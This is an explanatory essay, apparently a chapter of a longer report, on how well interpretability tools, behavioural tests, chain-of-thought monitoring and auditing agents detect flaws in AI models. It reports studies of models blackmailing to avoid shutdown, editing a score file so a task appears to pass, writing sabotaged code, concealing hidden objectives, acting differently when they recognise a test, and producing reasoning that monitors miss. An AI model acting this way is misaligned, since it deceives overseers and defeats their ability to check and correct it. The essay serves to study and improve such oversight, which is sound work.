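Some earlier tools produced convincing explanations that had little to do with the model. The best-known are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. But maps from some popular methods barely changed. They mostly traced the edges of objects in the image, which looks like an explanation because people recognise objects by their edges. Other methods, including the simplest, passed the test.

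An explanation can also reflect the network faithfully without helping anyone find a fault. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on cues unrelated to the task, such as a tag or a blurred background, and tested whether three kinds of explanation would expose this. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know what the cue was, especially when it was hard to see, like the blur. Some also made sound classifiers appear to rely on a false cue. Auditors usually don't know the cue in advance, so this result matters more for auditing than the one about random weights.

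Labels for the parts of a language model have misled people too. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, by collecting the sentences that activated each neuron most. Within one collection of text, a neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme. In another collection, the same neuron's top sentences could share a different, equally obvious theme, so someone who looked at only one collection could be confident in a wrong label.

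In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the most influential negative result about sparse autoencoders. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those used for training. Simple probes did this almost perfectly. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

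This was a fair test of whether sparse autoencoders improve on simpler probes when labelled examples exist. It is weaker evidence about faults nobody has labelled, which a probe can't be trained to find. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a similar pattern in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked out individual neurons in openly available models and used them to detect harmful text, without any training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

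### Hours for each prompt

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model even then, and chose the prompts themselves, so the share might be lower for ordinary use. They wrote that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation in the successful cases, even on short and simple prompts, and that the tools themselves might have produced some of what it showed.

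Understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Agents often write more than 5,000 words of reasoning in an afternoon. If a 50-word prompt takes three hours and the effort grows in proportion to length, 5,000 words would take 300 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work.

Researchers have since automated parts of this work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that traces a model's steps through its own neurons. It doesn't require training a dictionary first, which removes a large expense and one source of error. AI agents can now also do much of the remaining work of finding out what each neuron does.

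In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another AI model could tell a passage that activated a neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and put these estimates in its place, the estimates repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The AI could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

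These tests are much better than asking whether a description sounds right, because a wrong description would usually fail them. Still, an auditor who used the descriptions to search a large body of text could get too many false alarms, as a developer can with an AI code reviewer. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the description wrongly flags 5% of the others, the auditor would get about 50 false alarms for every real case. Even a correct description of each neuron would only begin to explain an answer that thousands of them produced together.

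### Are individual neurons readable?

Most researchers stopped trying to understand models through single neurons years ago. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the Anthropic paper that made sparse autoencoders popular, said that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, one neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. If that is right, researchers can't interpret the neurons directly and need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

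In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the original examples of superposition in image models. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in the best-known of these models to flaws in its design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, between 99% and 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

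For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% could not yet be explained. Many halves that seemed to mix unrelated jobs made sense in light of how they had developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

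The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata says, because it depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools probably explain some of the difference, but the two projects also studied different models and applied different standards, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress.

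*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written under a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provided more careful support a month later. It examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, responded both to mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to mentions of the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. An automatic description of when the neuron was active had not mentioned John.

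Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. These findings partly answer Bolukbasi and colleagues, who judged neurons by the text that activated them. Their worry about narrow samples remains, because a neuron may still behave unexpectedly on text that nobody sampled.

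Some of the disagreement may come from people talking about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress concepts in the list of numbers that passes between layers, where space is short, and not in the neurons, where the interference would do too much harm. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how this kind of compression can create a strong connection between two features that never occur together, because they share the same limited space. Someone trying to read the model like a program could mistake that connection for a function that does not exist. A researcher could therefore label every part of a model correctly and still misunderstand how the parts work together.

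### More to read in larger models

Even if most neurons have a clear function, an auditor still has to know how many matter at once. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations among the neurons they studied and switched off the rest. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by just 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took that 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

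| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 23 times | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 7 times | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 4 times | 1.4 times |

In all four families the number of neurons grew more slowly than model size, which is mildly encouraging. But a person who read one perfect neuron description per second would need four hours for a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 79 hours in the largest. That is too slow for an audit, so people will need software, and probably other AI models, to pick out the neurons that matter and summarise them.

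An auditor with a specific question can ignore most of the neurons, since many of them presumably handle grammar and other routine work. But the 2.9% limit can understate how much an auditor needs to examine, because loss is an average over ordinary text. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, researchers could delete every neuron responsible without visibly changing the loss.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to the models people most want to audit. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. But the leading American laboratories don't publish their models' designs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques would work on those models, but expects at least some to carry over.

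### One check among several

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether researchers look inside them or only test them from outside. According to an abstract of the post, Nanda gives three main reasons for doubting methods that look inside: they make errors, researchers have no correct answer to compare their explanations with, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent.

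The last reason seems the hardest to overcome, because finding no deception inside a model is weak evidence that there is none, just as it is in tests. The tools capture too little of the model to rule out deception in the parts they miss.

Researchers can partly get around the lack of correct answers. They can train a model to have a known flaw and see whether a tool finds it, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose on its own. They can also test whether an explanation predicts something new, as Tigges and colleagues did.

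Nanda still supports looking inside models, since a sufficiently intelligent system could get around outside tests. He wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence, and he thinks it will improve reliability, though not to a high level. He has also come to favour simple tools, and told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique that actually work".

The two best-known interpretability teams have both moved towards more practical goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within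 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't mention and tracing its causes.

This change suggests that the people who know the problem best don't expect to understand a whole model soon, and it is often seen as an admission of defeat. But Lindsey says the company also made the change because it now needs these tools to investigate real incidents. Newer Claude models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more than they used to.

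One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, researchers calculate how activity at a given layer affects the chance that the model will produce that word, now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They can then apply the lens to the model's activity at any moment to list the words it is most likely to use, even if it never writes them. This takes little enough computation to run on many transcripts.

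Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used the lens. The model's task was to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. While the model was typing the false figures, the lens returned the word "manipulation". A careful reader could have caught the edit from the transcript alone, but the word is evidence that the model had not simply misunderstood the task.

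A second case is a better test of what the lens can add. Researchers had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. When they applied the lens at the start of the model's responses to ordinary coding requests, it returned words such as "secretly" and "fraud", even where the output looked unremarkable. It returned no such words for an unmodified model. An auditor would want this sort of warning, though the researchers already knew that the flaw was there.

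The lens also misses more than nine-tenths of the model's activity. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part it can read, Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills apparently don't pass through the readable part. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says a harmful habit might also bypass it if training had reinforced the habit enough. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model.

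Looking inside a model can also correct a false impression from tests. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then show that it scores badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined models treated this way to remove cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The low scores were accurate but did not show that the knowledge was gone.

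### Is understanding keeping up?

The tools have improved. In 2025 a person spent hours analyzing one short prompt, and by late 2026 agents could describe neurons on their own and a lens that needs little compute could scan whole transcripts. But the models have also become larger, work for much longer at a time, and do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

The published figures do not show whether understanding is growing faster than model complexity, because they measure different things: a quarter of prompts, 90% of half-neurons and a tenth of internal activity. They also come from different models, and most of the encouraging results on neurons come from open models that are some way behind the best. People can cite the neuron results as evidence that understanding is growing faster, or the goals that both teams have set aside as evidence of the opposite.

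A better measure would be the share of a current leading model's behaviour that researchers can explain in a fixed time. They would draw a random sample from real use, including single steps from long agent runs, and spend up to perhaps two hours on each case, with any AI help they liked. They would then have to use each explanation to predict how the behaviour would change if someone altered the prompt or switched off certain components. Another team would make the changes and count the correct predictions.

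The score would need a baseline, because people can often predict a model's behaviour just by reading the prompt and the answer. An explanation based on the model's internals should get credit only for improving on those predictions. The test would also need a separate set of cases that includes rare harmful behaviour, because a method could explain 95% of ordinary use and miss everything an auditor cares about. Researchers should also report how often they raised false alarms on those cases.

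The result would be most informative if developers repeated the test on every major release with the same time limit. If the share of behaviour researchers could explain rose from 20% to 30% over three releases, they would be catching up with the models, even though most behaviour remained unexplained. A fall from 20% to 10% would mean they were falling behind, even if they had labelled twice as many neurons.

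## Do tests and written reasoning still show how a model will behave?

Auditors who can't explain a model's internals can still watch what it does. In a behavioural test, they give the model some cases, record how it acts, and use the results to predict how it will act in use. A driving test can mislead if the learner has practised only the test route, or drives carefully only while the examiner is in the car. Tests of AI models have the same two weaknesses. When Anthropic finds an alarming transcript in an audit, it asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model acts in the audit as it would outside one.

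### Practising the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They generated many similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which an AI resisted the temptation. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also gave ethical reasons for resisting lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%.

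Anyone who looked only at those tests would have thought the problem was almost solved, but the model did no better on separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

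Training on a different set of data, conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, did improve the results of a separate audit. It also matched the best result on the three tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text. A better test score can therefore reflect a real improvement, but the score alone doesn't show whether it does. An auditor also needs to know what the developer trained on, or to have test cases unlike anything in the training data.

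### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. During a 2025 test of political flattery, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the evaluators, "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025). The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but that misses any recognition the model doesn't write down.

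Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark, and used the share of "test" answers as a score. The chance that a model scored a random test transcript higher than a random real one ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

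Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to recognize one unprompted. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on details unrelated to awareness. In one experiment, for instance, all the models judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Human judgment is an imperfect standard too, since the raters in *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* often disagreed about whether a scenario was realistic.

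Developers publish some rates in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The 2025 figures below come from Li and colleagues. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes Anthropic's findings, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Where researchers looked | Share of runs with signs of recognition |
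|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Reasoning in Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | What the model wrote, over the course of training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Internal activity in Anthropic's main behavioural tests | About 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Reasoning in Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | 41.1% at very high reasoning effort, 50.6% at maximum |
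| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Reasoning in simulated coding work | 9.6% |

These figures don't form a trend, because they come from different tests and methods. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did compare two models on the same tests at the same reasoning effort. References to being tested appeared in 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs and 41.1% of Astra's.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments in which covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers deleted the passages where a model recognised a test, and less common when they inserted such passages from other runs. This is good evidence that recognition affects behaviour, though it explained only part of the difference. The size of the effect probably varies between models. Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5,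 although that model mentions tests much more often than its predecessors.

A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks the situation isn't real. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute did not yet know whether this was the case.

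If a model behaves better in tests it recognises, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate *q* in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and recognises a random share *a* of the runs. The measured rate is then (1 − *a*)*q*. If *a* is 50%, the real rate is twice the measured one, which an auditor could allow for. After 1,000 runs with no misbehaviour, the auditor could still be 95% confident that the real rate is below about 0.6%, compared with 0.3% if the model recognised none of the runs. If *a* is 99%, the model fails to recognise only about ten of the runs, and the limit rises to 26%.

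Nobody knows *a*, because written reasoning gives only a minimum for it. Recognition also varies with the scenario. Mythos Preview clearly mentioned being tested mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to indicate testing, so the tests of the most serious misbehaviour may be the least reliable.

Evaluators have started to discount their own results. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the blackmail tests and two similar ones because the model often recognised them, according to a system card passage quoted in Willison (2025). Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas of this kind, which may be one reason they recognised the tests. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the model often mentioned being tested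 and Apollo had only three days.

### Who seems to be asking

In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, a Transluce study of how models treat different users, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter of the identities were well-known people in AI. The others were invented employees of the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and handle borderline requests.

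When the user appeared to be one of the well-known AI figures rather than an ordinary user, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve a problem. Some names had larger effects. Claude's confidence in its predicted actions fell by 5 points when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, but the difference was statistically significant in only 16.

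Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, yet their behaviour still shifted. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, also recent, mentioned the user in 63% of cases. Zhong and colleagues could see only summaries of the Claude Sonnet models' reasoning, and a summary may leave out a passing mention.

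These low rates are compatible with Apollo's high ones because the tasks were different. Apollo designed its scenarios to tempt a model into deception, which gives the model more reason to suspect a test than an ordinary question from a named user does. The shifts Transluce found are small and mostly harmless, but an auditor who read only the reasoning would usually have missed them. To find them, Zhong and colleagues had to run the same task under different names and compare the results.

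### Tests built from real work

Real interactions make better test cases than invented ones for forecasting ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's.

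Astra's rate is about one in 1,600, so a set of 2,000 tasks would probably have turned up only one or two cases. The simulation was also fairly realistic. A judge model shown the original and new versions of a conversation side by side picked Astra's new version as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. On tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

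This check doesn't address the possibility that flags fell partly because the monitor could see less. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and it found in other measurements that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

Experts disagree about how far real interactions can replace invented tests. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, because past conversations show how a model handles the work people already give it, but only invented scenarios can test a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

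### Why written reasoning can expose a problem

A model's actions often fit more than one explanation. If a model does badly at safety research, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose, but its chain of thought might.

There are two reasons to expect the chain of thought to be informative. First, a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each word, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Second, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that if developers reward only the outcome and leave the reasoning alone, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look good.

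In 2025 Korbak and colleagues, a large group from several leading laboratories and other institutions, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". It is fragile because a developer can lose it through ordinary design decisions, such as training on the content of the reasoning or adopting a model that reasons without words. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites research by Baker and colleagues, who found that training a model against a monitor produced reasoning that the monitor failed to catch.

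A model's written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, faithful reasoning would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

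An auditor therefore can't treat the chain of thought as a complete explanation of an answer. The experiment is weaker evidence about long and difficult misbehaviour, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out but would probably need to write out more of its reasoning to carry out a complicated plan.

### Less to read in newer models

OpenAI now measures how much one model, the monitor, can infer from another model's reasoning. The monitor might have to tell whether a hint changed an answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether a program cheats. Its score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

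Monitors that could read a model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions, so the reasoning is still worth reading. But they scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less and more often writes almost nothing. Giving auditors more time would not help with that. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length, though not in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra justified them on other grounds in its reasoning.

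Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But monitors that also saw the reasoning generally did worse with Astra.

Anthropic has reported milder signs of the same change. It described Claude Mythos 5's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

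Three days after OpenAI released Astra, Pachocki wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (CoT is short for chain of thought). The admission carries some weight, because he also calls this monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. He gives three causes:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
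- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. OpenAI tests this with harmless instructions, such as to reason only in lower-case letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.
- Models can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

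Some critics also blame the design of the models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly, doing more computation before each word. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

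### Hard tasks still need written reasoning

The best argument for continuing to read the chain of thought is that a model can't easily leave out steps it needs. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal such steps inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of missing something may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes similar evidence from a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues' hints were also cues that a model can use without showing any work.

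This protection covers fewer tasks as models become able to do harder ones without writing out their reasoning. It may be incomplete even for tasks that require written reasoning, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates.

Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. Pachocki hopes to make reasoning easier to monitor again and to combine it with signals from inside the model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models directly for monitorability. As with the blackmail tests, a model trained to score well on one measure may not be easier to monitor elsewhere, so researchers would have to check it on tasks not used in training.

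Outsiders also need figures they can compare from one model to the next. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that monitoring depends on and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each. One condition is that models still need written reasoning for complex work. If developers disclosed these indicators for every major release, an auditor could see which kinds of task a model had begun to do without written reasoning, and stop relying on the chain of thought for those tasks.

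## How well do human and AI auditors find known problems?

An auditor's success rate is the share of existing problems that the auditor finds, so nobody can calculate it without knowing how many problems exist. If an audit finds three problems in a model, the model may have had only those three, or it may have had thirty. Anthropic's search of old software gave no detection rate because the total number of problems in the software was unknown.

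Researchers get around this by planting a problem themselves. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. The second team isn't told what the flaw is, because a problem is much easier to find once somebody has described it, as one of the code review experiments showed.

### One motive behind dozens of odd habits

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an objective and conceal it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and had dozens of other odd habits. Auditors had to find the one motive that explained them all. It was a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the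 scoring instead of doing the task well.

Finding the motive is harder than listing the habits, but more useful. A developer who knows only about the chocolate habit can train it away, but the motive will go on producing others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the motive.

Access to the training data seems to matter a great deal in this game. The interpretability tools that helped auditors win led them from the model's odd behaviour back to the data that caused it. When Anthropic later tested auditors without access to that data, they won less than 3% of the time, even with interpretability tools. A new tool that turns a model's activations into English sentences raised their win rate to between 12% and 15%. Auditors of real models may well face the same difficulty, because the data behind a flaw can be extremely rare,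 and some flaws may not come from any particular data.

Three wins in four attempts is too small a sample to give a reliable success rate, and the teams couldn't play again because they already knew the answer. AI agents can play the same game hundreds of times because each run starts with no memory of the last.

### Auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such agents. One of them played the game above, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data, and won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

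Chance alone would produce some of that gain. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time, though somebody would still have to pick the right answer out of the four. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be slightly inflated.

Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that the researchers named. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The last agent had no particular problem to look for. It held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A reader of the post commented that the agents had missed research sandbagging and hard-coded test answers, which are among the more dangerous behaviours on the list.

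In October 2025, Anthropic released a similar tool, Petri, for anyone to use. The user supplies short instructions describing situations to try. An auditor model acts out each situation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript for misbehaviour. In tests of 14 leading models with 111 instructions, Petri brought out deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight.

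Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. The third version can test a model with the instructions and software it has in real use. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has since taken over Petri's development so that the tool is independent of any AI laboratory.

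These results show that Petri finds problems, but not how many it misses. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues measured this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) with five models, including three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

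Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge model had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but that evidence was lost when they were summarised with thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This is a good division of labour between model and human, though the saboteurs were easy to catch because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

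### AuditBench

A tool that works on one model may fail on another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

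An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Each run ended with up to ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
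| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods are simple and need no access to the model's internals. They work only when a helper model generates many varied prompts, because the agent uses them poorly by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. A tool can therefore produce good evidence and still not help the auditor. Other tools misled the agent. Models made "more honest" often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

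The agent's success also varied widely between models. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a naturally flawed model would resemble.

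Two features of the scoring make these rates look better than they would in practice. Someone who received ten guesses from a real audit would have to investigate all of them, and at least nine would usually be wrong. Every model in the set also has a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

The rates also depend on how well the tool is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better way to steer a model towards honesty. An investigator using it found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% using the original version and 42% to 44% using neither. Reworking a tool that had looked harmful made it much more useful, but this result comes from the models that are easier to audit.

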